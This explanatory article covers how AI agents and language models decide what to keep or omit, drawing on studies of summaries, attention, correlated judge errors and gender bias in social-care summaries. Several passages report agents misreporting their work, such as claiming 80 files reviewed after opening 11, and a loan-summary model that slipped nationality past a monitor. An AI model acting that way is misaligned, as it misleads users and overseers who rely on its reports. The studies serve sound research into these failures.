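# Salience judgments in AI agents and the risk of systematic blind spots

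## What salience judgments are and how an agent can miss something

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, with a language model choosing each step, such as which file to open, which search to run, or what to write at the end. Suppose a company gives an agent a folder of 200 contracts and asks for a two-page report on the risks. The agent can't fit everything into two pages, so it has to select what to include. A salience judgment is a system's decision, explicit or implicit, about how much a piece of information matters. Most of these decisions are implicit. The agent may leave a clause out of the report without recording in its log that the clause was unimportant, and the manager who reads the report has no reason to look for it.

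An omission is information in the source that should be in the output but is not, as when the folder holds a contract that lets a supplier triple its prices and the report doesn't mention it. A commission is content that the agent wrongly added or altered, such as a penalty clause that appears in none of the contracts. The manager can catch a commission by looking up the clause, but to catch an omission, somebody has to go back through the folder, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Researchers have also given omissions less attention. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on models that read images, point out that tests of "hallucination" mostly look for invented objects and largely overlook a model's failure to use evidence that is present.

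Some omissions happen by chance, and a second run of the same agent would catch the missed item. A blind spot is a kind of item that an agent misses repeatedly and predictably, such as risks that appear in a scanned appendix.

### Four points at which an item can drop out

A clause can drop out at four points between the folder and the report. The agent may never open the file that contains it. The agent may read the file but give the clause too little weight. It may weigh the clause properly and still leave it out of the report. Or the clause may disappear when software compresses the agent's working history.

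*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), published in the business magazine Fortune in July, describes a stark case of unopened files. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check 80 files one by one, report any problems and repair those it could. The agent reported all 80 as done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, because the magazine heard about this user from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

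In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on five file-review tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Every folder fitted inside each model's context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, so lack of room could not explain an unread file. The scoring was lenient, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The researchers had also planted defects in the folders. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had reached the model, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, and simpler folders had not reliably led agents to leave files unread, so 67.9% is a poor guide to ordinary office work. The gap between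 83.2% and 1.8% probably generalises better.

One possible reason an agent skips files it has room to read is pressure to be concise. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, suggested to Nolan that developers apply this pressure to hold down costs, and that too much of it leaves models doing less than users asked. His explanation is untested. Other systems skip material by design. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent that retrieves roughly 100 candidate papers and selects 25 to 30 for full reading. If the screening step wrongly discards a paper, the loss is "silent and unrecoverable", since the paper's answer never appears in the final document even though the search found the paper. As a partial remedy, the designers let the screener keep a paper at the depth of its abstract, as a third option besides reading it in full or discarding it.

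An agent can open a file and still not use what is in it. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of failure by showing models pictures and asking, for example, for the height of an unfamiliar bottle. A person might estimate it from an ID card lying nearby, since such cards have a standard size, but the question didn't mention the card. The researchers had first checked that models could recognise such reference objects when asked, which they did more than 99% of the time, and had screened out cases where a model lacked the necessary background fact. One small model, InternVL3.5-1B, still averaged only 28% accuracy across ten kinds of task, even with a 10% margin of error on numerical answers. Some of its errors may come from poor measuring rather than from overlooking the reference object. But Huang and colleagues describe a model processing the object named in the question and treating everything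 around it as background, and the same could easily happen with the contracts. An agent told to look for "financial risks" may pass over a safety clause that would cost far more.

An agent can also find material and then leave it out of its report. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research a question and write it up, used the same method to score both the material each agent retrieved and its final report on 24 cases. Of the seven models, Qwen3.8 Max retained the most, at 65.6% of the checklist items that its retrieved material had fully covered. This kind of loss is hard to separate from underweighting. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents failed to report 16.8% of the planted defects for which every relevant line had reached the model. A log of the files and lines an agent read does not show whether the model underrated those defects while reading or dropped them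 while writing.

Finally, an agent's working history can outgrow its context window on a long job. Many agents then use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. The agent does every later step without whatever the summary omits, which can include the user's instructions. Fortune (2026) reported on an agent that had worked for weeks in a test inbox and then lost its user's original instruction while working in the real one.

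### Misses and concealment

The 80-file case contains both kinds of error. The agent risked omitting whatever the 69 unopened files held, and its statement that all 80 were done was an error of commission. A lie requires more than a false statement. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, requires an agent to mislead another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a stricter standard, strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To establish strategic deception, an investigator has to make claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which the output does not show.

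Their loan example shows the difficulty. Another team had trained a model to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of the model decided on each loan from the summary alone. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might equally have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some applicants, with no representation of why. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex because the training was so narrow, but they say that confirming this would require further investigation. They suggest varying the prompt to change what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

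The sentence "all 80 files are done" has the same problem. An agent might write it because it lost track of which files it had opened, because training rewarded reports that sound complete, or because it was hiding a gap it had noticed. The user sees the same words in each case. The tool log shows that the statement was false and that the model had access to evidence against it, but the model may still have believed the statement.

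Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by defining an overclaim, without reference to intent, as a final response that asserts work which the agent's own record contradicts. Among the runs that left files untouched, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8%, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took a similar approach to real conversations between developers and coding agents. They checked 435 work reports against the preceding conversation and tool records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired the setup of a database, but its new routine discarded every command because each block began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user restarted the server,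 met the same errors and complained. Nothing in the episode suggests that the agent knew its report was false when it wrote it.

Whether an agent misses something or conceals it, the harm to the person relying on its report may be the same. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of old poker-playing computers, which cost gamblers money whether or not anything inside them intended to deceive. The distinction matters more to someone designing a check, because only a system that conceals things might work against the check.

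### Attention weights and importance

One might hope to read salience judgments directly from a model's internals, and a mechanism called attention looks like the obvious place.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention is the step that mixes information between tokens. For example, when a model updates its representation of "leaks" in "the valve leaks", it computes a matching score for each token, say 2 for "the", 1 for "valve" and 0 for "leaks" itself. It then raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each result by their total, 11.11, to get attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The weights sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Each token also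 has a value, which is normally another list of numbers but is simplified here to a single number. If the values are 0.5, 4 and 6, the output is their weighted sum, 0.33 + 0.98 + 0.54, or about 1.85.

In this example "the" takes two thirds of the weight but supplies only 18% of the output, because its value is small. Real models behave similarly. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that the first token of a text in LLaMA-3.1-8B receives 0.708 of the attention on average but contributes only 0.142 of the output. Their measure of contribution multiplies the attention weight by the relative size of the token's value and by how closely that value points in the direction of the output. When they removed tokens in order of rank, this measure was more reliable than raw attention weights at identifying the tokens a model needed. This gap does not appear in every model.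 *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that a few heavily attended tokens add almost nothing to the output in several models that read images, but that the same pattern of attention has a real function in Gemma-4.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that very different attention weights can yield equivalent predictions. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) replies that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect, and isolates a part of the attention matrix that does have a causal role in the output. *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that some attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own weights) track what a model keeps in its summaries, strongly for chat dialogues and weakly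 for news articles. Attention therefore carries some information about salience. But a weight describes one mixing step in one head, and even the small Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads. No single weight can show whether a price clause matters to this manager, because that depends on the whole task.

### Recall, precision and shared misses

An agent's internals don't directly show what it judged salient, so most studies measure misses from its output. Suppose the folder holds ten real risks and the agent's report lists eight items, six of them real. Recall is the share of the relevant items that the report captures, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the reported items that are relevant, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Omissions lower recall and commissions lower precision. The manager can work out precision by checking the eight reported items. Working out recall requires knowing that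 the folder holds ten risks, so someone must read the whole folder or, like Smyth and colleagues, plant defects in advance.

A recall figure can also obscure a blind spot. An agent with 80% recall may have a one-in-five chance of missing any given risk, or it may find every risk except those in scanned appendices, which make up a fifth of the total. Running the agent again would recover most of the missed risks in the first case but none in the second.

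The same goes for adding a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 risks. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 4 of the risks (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they share a blind spot and miss the same 20, the second reviewer adds confidence without catching any more risks. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *p* of the risks and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

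Language models' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. At that correlation, the formula above gives about 10 of the 100 risks missed by both reviewers. Kohli also uses the correlation to calculate that the panel is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Difficult items explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten models is worth 3.51 independent judges.

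Better models may not help, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capability rises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. These are errors on questions with set answers, not omissions from reports, but Zhou and colleagues also found that models have broadly similar priorities in what they keep when they summarise.

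Kim and colleagues came closer to the problem of omission by simulating a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm instead picked a language model at random to do the ranking, around 20% of applicants got none.

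## What language models keep when a summary must be short

When a model leaves a fact out of a summary, it has in effect ranked that fact below the ones it kept. Researchers can estimate this ranking by giving the model less and less space and recording which facts disappear first.

### The method of shrinking summaries

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) has models summarise the same document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. It assumes that a model short of space drops the least important material first. Observed salience is the importance inferred from what the model keeps.

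To compare the content of summaries rather than their wording, the researchers looked at which questions each summary could answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads sample summaries of different lengths and writes questions that most documents of the same kind would answer, such as "What is the main outcome or effect observed?"
2. Software groups questions that mean the same thing, and the researchers merge the remaining duplicates by hand. This left between 10 and 21 questions for each kind of document.
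3. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each question from the full document and splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
4. A checking model decides, claim by claim, whether a given summary supports it.

A summary's score on a question is the share of the claims that it supports:

*f*(*t*, *s*) = (1 / |*A*ₜ|) × Σ *e*(*a*, *s*)

*t* is the question, *s* is the summary and |*A*ₜ| is the number of claims in the full document's answer. The term *e*(*a*, *s*) equals 1 if the summary supports claim *a* and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the claims.

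Suppose a report on a drug trial answers the question "Who took part?" with six claims: the participants were adults, they had type 2 diabetes, there were 600 of them, they were randomly assigned to treatments, 300 took the new drug, and 300 took a placebo. A short summary reads "In 600 adults with type 2 diabetes, the new drug lowered blood sugar." It supports only the first three claims, so it scores 3/6, or 0.5. Averaging these scores over all the documents that answer the question gives one score for each question and summary length. If a question still scores well at 10 words, the model treats it as important.

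The researchers tested thirteen models, from OLMo and Llama 2 to GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or earlier. The models summarised four kinds of text: 200 abstracts of randomised medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The researchers chose unusual summarising tasks because the models were unlikely to have been trained on many ready-made examples. Each model wrote five summaries of each document at each length, so the researchers could compare runs.

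The researchers also collected stated salience, which is how important a model or person says something is when asked directly. The models and 18 human experts rated every question from 1 (least important) to 5 (most important). Three physicians rated the questions about trials, and five people rated each of the other sets.

### Observed and stated salience

The models dropped information in a clear order. Even 10-word summaries of trial abstracts usually covered what the study was about and which condition it treated. Study design and statistical significance mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts covered the effects fairly consistently, so the models were not simply keeping whatever trial abstracts usually contain.

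The table gives rank correlations averaged over the four kinds of text. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The random baseline is the result of the same calculation without a model, for example when the "summary" is text picked at random from the document.

| Comparison | Models (average) | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Observed salience, one run against another | 0.98 | 0.92 |
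| Stated salience, one run against another | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Stated against observed salience | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Stated salience against human ratings | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Observed salience against human ratings | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The figure of 0.98 is weak evidence that models have fixed priorities, because random text scores 0.92. Some questions are probably easier to answer from any excerpt, and averaging over a hundred or so documents makes the ranking of questions by difficulty stable however the text is selected. Checking whether two runs of one model keep the same claims from the same document is a better test. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, runs of the same model scored about 0.80 for trial abstracts and 0.75 for the other texts. The priorities are therefore stable, though less so than 0.98 suggests.

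Stated salience was much less reliable. OLMo's ratings hardly correlated from one run to the next (0.20), while GPT-4o's were fairly consistent (0.76). But GPT-4o's ratings correlated at only 0.50 with what its summaries kept, and the highest such correlation for any model was 0.56, for GPT-4o-mini. Asking a model what it treats as important is therefore a poor way to predict what it will leave out.

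Statistical results are the clearest example. All three physicians gave the question about significant statistical results the top rating of 5, and one called these results the main thing physicians look for. The models' stated rating was 4.0, but the question's observed salience in their summaries, converted to the same scale, was 2.5. The pattern was reversed for the implications and recommendations that a trial's authors draw from their findings. Physicians rated these 2.0, and one commented that readers should decide such things for themselves, but their observed salience was 4.6. A doctor reading these summaries would tend to get the authors' advice and miss the numbers needed to judge it.

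The score of 2.5 may exaggerate the neglect of statistical results, however, because it is a share of claims. A full answer about these results could include a dozen separate figures, so a summary that reports only the most important one would still score low.

### Human ratings as a yardstick

The last row of the table makes it hard to draw a simple conclusion about how well models agree with people. Observed salience correlated with human ratings at 0.24, but random text correlated at 0.22. On trial abstracts, random text (0.31) did better than several of the models. On meetings, by contrast, the four models with individual figures scored between 0.51 and 0.59, against 0.16 for random text, although the overall average for meetings was only 0.31. These correlations are imprecise because there were only ten questions about meetings.

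Part of the problem is that the raters disagreed with each other. The average correlation between two raters was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for trials, but only 0.26 for the language-technology papers and 0.16 for astrophysics. No model could agree closely with all five astrophysicists when their own ratings differed so much. Trienes and colleagues also warn that the ratings are not a gold standard, because people may not write summaries that reflect what they rate as important. The physicians might well have dropped some statistics too if they had been limited to 50 words.

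A more recent study measured human priorities differently and found a more favourable result. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models' choices with passages that ordinary readers had highlighted on 120 web pages, each with at least twelve readers. Both authors work for Glasp, which makes a highlighting tool. They asked models to rank the sentences on each page by importance and kept the top fifth. Readers tend to highlight long sentences and sentences near the top, so the study compared each highlighted sentence with others of similar length and position on the same page. GPT-5.4's top fifth included 38.4% of the highlighted sentences and 19.9% of the comparable ones.

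For comparison, one human reader per page was scored in the same way, on the 92 pages where a reader had highlighted enough. The human readers' preference for sentences that others had highlighted was 18.2 percentage points, compared with 18.4 for GPT-5.4 and 23.0 for Claude Opus 5. On this task, current models therefore predict what readers will highlight about as well as an individual reader does. A word-counting method from 1958 scored about half as high, at 8.8 points on the full set of pages. The models' preference also weakens when the summary must be very short. GPT-5.4's fell to 8.3 points when it could keep only one sentence in twenty.

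Nakayashiki and Watanabe say they can't fully explain the conflict with the earlier study, but they suggest three possible reasons: highlighting a page is different from rating questions, ranking sentences is different from writing a summary, and the earlier study did not control for length and position. The second seems especially important, because ranking sentences on request measures stated salience, or something close to it, and stated salience was already the better match with human ratings in 2025, at 0.53 for GPT-4o. The newer models may have become good at picking out what matters when asked without a similar improvement in their summaries, which the highlighting study didn't test.

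When GPT-5.4 was asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight, instead of which were important to keep, its advantage fell from 15.8 points to 7.4. Since the wording of a prompt can change a model's stated priorities this much, we can learn little about any fixed ranking from a single set of ratings.

### Looking for importance inside the model

Zhou and colleagues measured importance more simply and then looked for traces of it inside the models. Seven models each summarised every document ten times, at lengths from 10 to 100 words in steps of 10. A word's importance is the share of the ten summaries that contain it, so a name that appears in eight of them scores 0.8. The documents were 3,000 news articles, 819 chat conversations and 100 French call-centre dialogues, which gave 274,330 summaries in total. About half of the scored words appeared in only one of the ten summaries.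 Only 6–8% scored 0.8 or more, and these were mainly names and central events.

The researchers then compared these scores with the attention weights inside each model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best attention head scored 0.77 on chat conversations, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the most important words. TextRank, an older method that ranks words by how they connect to other words in the text, scored 0.54. About 68% of the ten words this head attended to most were important, but they made up only 36% of all the important words.

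A second test used probes, which are small networks trained to predict a word's importance from the numbers a larger language model uses to represent that word. The language model updates these numbers in a series of layers, and probes worked best on the middle-to-late layers, after the model has processed the individual words but before it produces its output. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on models whose weights had been replaced with random values, and these probes scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Training a language model therefore adds some information about importance to its layers, but a probe can predict importance to a fair degree without it.

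Neither test shows that a model uses this information to select what to keep. Suppose a layer records which words are people's names. Names tend to appear in summaries, so a probe could predict importance from that layer even if the model selected content some other way. A causal test would change the representation, for instance by making a price clause look more important, and check whether the clause then appears in the summary. Zhou and colleagues leave such experiments to future work. Until someone does them, a probe might help predict omissions, but it is not a proven way to prevent them.

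### Whether priorities follow model families

If models from different developers had different priorities, a user could use one model to catch another's omissions. In both summary studies, language models resembled each other quite closely, but the findings differ on the role of model family (a line of models from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen).

Trienes and colleagues compared which claims each pair of models kept. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than unrelated models, apart from isolated cases such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o on trial abstracts. Newer and larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini, regardless of developer. Zhou and colleagues found that models cluster more by family than by size, and that the clusters are clearer for news articles than for chats.

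Several differences in method could explain this. The most important is probably the unit of comparison. Two Qwen models that favour the same vocabulary will look alike in a count of words, even if a Llama model conveys the same facts in other terms. A comparison of claims ignores most differences in wording. The choice of models matters too. Four of Zhou's seven were different sizes of Qwen2.5, which probably shared much of their training, while the Llama models in the earlier study spanned three generations. One team used technical texts and transcripts, and the other used news and conversations. The teams also used different statistics, and the family clusters come from a two-dimensional map of the distances between models, which simplifies those distances. Running both measures on the same summaries would show which explanation is right, but neither team did this.

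The claim-based result is more relevant for catching missing facts, since a second model that uses different words but selects the same facts would not help. Newer studies also suggest that models from different companies select similar content. In the highlighting experiment, 45.5% of the sentences chosen by either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 5 were chosen by both, compared with 12.1% for random choices. This is partly because some sentences really are more important than others, which any two competent readers would notice.

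In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) studied priorities that competent readers disagree about. They asked eight models, each from a different product line, 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Kimi K3. They set word limits starting at 50 and checked the answers against a list of 243 arguments for and against. They counted an argument as top priority for a model if it appeared in at least half of that model's runs at every limit from 50 to 200 words.

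All eight models prioritized libertarian arguments over authoritarian ones and left-wing arguments over right-wing ones. The average lean was 0.30 on the social scale and 0.18 on the economic scale, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 for a model that treated every argument alike. The economic result is less certain because only nine questions bear on it. The models shared a lean but did not necessarily keep the same arguments, and the study did not assess which arguments were sound. Still, if someone asked a second model whether the first had been fair, the second would have the same lean.

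### Summaries of 150 novels

A summary of a novel must leave out much more than a summary of a trial abstract. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The novels averaged about 147,000 tokens, and even the longest fit in every model's context window. Each model wrote four summaries per novel, with or without the full text and with or without Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. Chapters matched to many sentences were counted as important to the summariser, and those matched to none were counted as skipped.

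The share of chapters skipped depended heavily on the model. Wikipedia's summaries skipped 22% of chapters on average. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, while two small Qwen models skipped more than 40%. Length accounts for some of this, since GPT 5.4 wrote longer summaries than Wikipedia's editors and most of the other models wrote shorter ones. *FABLES* (2024), an earlier study of book summaries, found that older models left out key events in 33.3% to 65.4% of their summaries, depending on the model.

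The strongest models differed from Wikipedia more in which parts of the book they emphasized than in how much they skipped. Seven of the nine models emphasized the later part of the book more than Wikipedia did, and the difference was largest for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a scale from 0 (first chapter) to 1 (last chapter), the average sentence in a Wikipedia summary described a point at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for those two models. This average shift is small, but for GPT 5.4 much of it comes from a concentration of sentences about the very end of the book. *FABLES* had already reported that at least 20% of summaries by Claude 3 Opus overemphasized endings.

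Models behaved more like human summarisers in most respects when they had the full text of the book, but their emphasis on endings grew. Their average position was 0.53 with only the title and author, close to Wikipedia's, and 0.57 with the full text. The comparison is imperfect because 23% of sentences in the title-only summaries matched no chapter, against 5% with the full text, and smaller models in particular invented plot when they lacked the book. Still, the result suggests that the emphasis comes from how models handle a long text rather than from what they remember about famous novels.

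Hicke's team also looked at Qwen 3.5 9B's attention as it summarised four of the novels. For an average of 63% of summary sentences, the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. The figure was at least 86% for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, and at most 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. The model seems to attend to the right chapter less often in longer books, though four novels and one small model are limited evidence.

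Wikipedia's summaries are also an imperfect standard, because its editors follow the site's rules and a novelist or literary critic might weigh the chapters differently. The model that matched sentences to chapters made errors too, scoring 80 out of 100 against human annotators on the four novels used to test it. Still, the novels study shows, as the studies of short texts could not, that models from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI all gave the end of a book more weight than Wikipedia's editors did. A second model would therefore be a poor check on whether the first had neglected the middle.

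### Using one model to check another

Running a model again will recover what it omitted by chance, but not its blind spots. Trienes and colleagues suspect that most variation between runs comes from topics of medium or low importance, which a model sometimes includes when it has space.

Bringing in another developer's model may help less with omissions than with other errors. The small study *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about cancer research papers with those of experts. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers. Two smaller models did make such errors, but never the same ones, so each could in principle have caught the other's. However, the models tended to leave out the same information, and on questions about method they often ignored sample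 size, the country of the study and possible errors in the paper.

Research on models as judges gives more reason for caution, although it tests verdicts on fixed items rather than summaries. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Frontier judges from different developers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with one another. Smaller open models made quite different mistakes, but many more of them. Adding five of these models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the panel's independent evidence and raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the GPT, Claude and Grok trio. Kohli similarly found that a nine-model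 panel did little or no better than its best single member.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They had pairs of open models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. In one version of the test, which read each model's verdict from its internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. How often each model errs on its own matters at least as much as how closely their errors coincide, so a user would do better to choose a checker because it is accurate than because another company made it.

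The checker's method may matter more than the choice of model. If a second model writes its own summary and looks for differences, it applies its own observed salience, so both summaries may well omit the same facts. If it gets the full document and a direct question, such as whether the summary includes the main statistical results, it doesn't have to decide for itself that statistics are important. Even asking which missing facts matter most could help, because models rated statistical results at 4.0 when asked but treated them as a 2.5 when summarising. None of these studies tested such a check, and the effect of prompt wording on highlighting suggests that the results would depend on the question's phrasing.

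Trienes and colleagues advise users to tell a model explicitly which content has priority. The manager with 200 contracts could ask for every clause on price, termination and liability, then have a second model search the source for the same kinds of clause. This would cover the risks that the manager thought to list, but whether the summary included a strange clause outside those headings would still depend on the two models' priorities.

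## Care records with the gender swapped

People often disagree about which facts in a document matter most, so it is hard to show that a model has ranked them wrongly. A counterfactual swap avoids this problem by comparing a model with itself. The researcher copies a document, changes one attribute in the copy, such as the person's gender, and has the model summarise both versions. If the attribute is irrelevant to the task, both summaries should keep the same facts.

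*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied this test to social care records from a London local authority. Social workers use such records to judge how much help an older person needs and how urgently, so someone could miss out on care if a summary omits a condition. More than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), a press release from the London School of Economics, where Rickman works. It is unclear which models they use.

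### How the swap isolates gender

Rickman took the short descriptions of need that social workers write at assessments from the records of 3,046 older people, written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and dropped any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. Rickman then used Meta's Llama 3 model to correct the spelling of each text and rewrite it for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Discarding every pair whose sentences did not match in number and length left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

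In ordinary records, men and women differ in age, in illness and in how social workers write about them. If summaries of women's records mentioned fewer illnesses, the women might simply have been healthier. Within a swapped pair all of this stays the same. The formal standard is counterfactual fairness:

P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a</sub> = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a′</sub> = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*)

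*A* is the protected attribute (here gender), *X* is everything else in the record, and *Ŷ* is the model's output. The left side is the probability of output *y* with the gender as recorded, and the right side is the probability of the same output with the gender changed. If a model mentions Mrs Smith's chest infection in 70% of its summaries, it should mention it equally often for an otherwise identical Mr Smith. A model's wording is partly random, so one pair of summaries can differ by chance, and only a consistent difference across many pairs is evidence of bias.

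The matching check would not detect whether Llama 3 had replaced one ordinary word with another, although Rickman reports that the health terms used in the analysis appeared equally often in both versions. The test also can't show how models handle cases where gender matters. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a later audit of emergency triage, refines the swap by changing the gender and first name together in one condition and the gender alone in another. This separates the effect of the stated gender from that of the name.

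### What Gemma left out about women

Rickman tested two models from 2024, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each model summarised both versions of each record at six length settings, which makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The LSE press release gives the figure as 29,616 pairs, but that is the number of individual summaries.)

The study compared the summaries in three ways. Two classifiers scored the sentiment of each sentence. Rickman had rejected a third because it scored the male and female versions of the original texts differently, which would have biased the results. To compare themes, Rickman used software to count words from lists about physical health, mental health, appearance and subjective judgments such as "dirty" or "rude". Finally, Rickman compared individual words, and counted a word as different only if two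 statistical tests agreed.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of the three themes, while Gemma showed differences on all of them. The table shows how often each model used words from each theme.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
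| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health words and 8.1% more mental-health words for men than for women. Across its 3,702 summaries for each gender, the physical-health difference averages one extra word in every five or six summaries. The difference was small on average but uneven. From one record, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". From the female version of the same record, it wrote that she was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". A social worker who read only the second summary might reasonably give her lower priority.

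The word counts show the same pattern. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times against 105, and "disabled" 18 times against once. "Despite" was more common for women (753 against 478), often in sentences about how well a woman managed despite her impairments. Both sentiment classifiers rated the summaries about men as more negative, which fits with their more direct descriptions of illness. Some of this is what Rickman calls linguistic bias, where a model describes the same fact in different words. The rest is inclusion bias, a tendency to leave some groups or viewpoints out of summaries more often than others. Here, that meant leaving out women's conditions.

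Gemma could also have produced the gap by inventing illnesses for men. To check, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and compared the results with the source texts. The four models invented a diagnosis 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities, and 11 of those cases concerned women. The differences were therefore mostly omissions. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" where the woman's had "subsequent health complications".

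The way Gemma opened its summaries may partly explain the gap. It used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes". In a summary capped at 50 tokens, that opening takes space that could have gone to a diagnosis. If this were the main cause, the gap should shrink as the limit rises. Rickman tested for an interaction between length and gender only in the sentiment scores, where adding one did not significantly improve the model.

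The 2019 models, BART and T5, showed smaller differences, so Google's newer model was more biased than its older one, T5. BART used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, and T5 used "happy" 346 times for women and 472 times for men. In one pair, BART added that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but left this out for the man.

Rickman obtained similar results for Gemma and Llama 3 with about 400 synthetic case notes, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to the London records. The study did not test whether social workers make different decisions after reading the summaries, and an in-person assessment might correct some of the effect.

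### Results from later models

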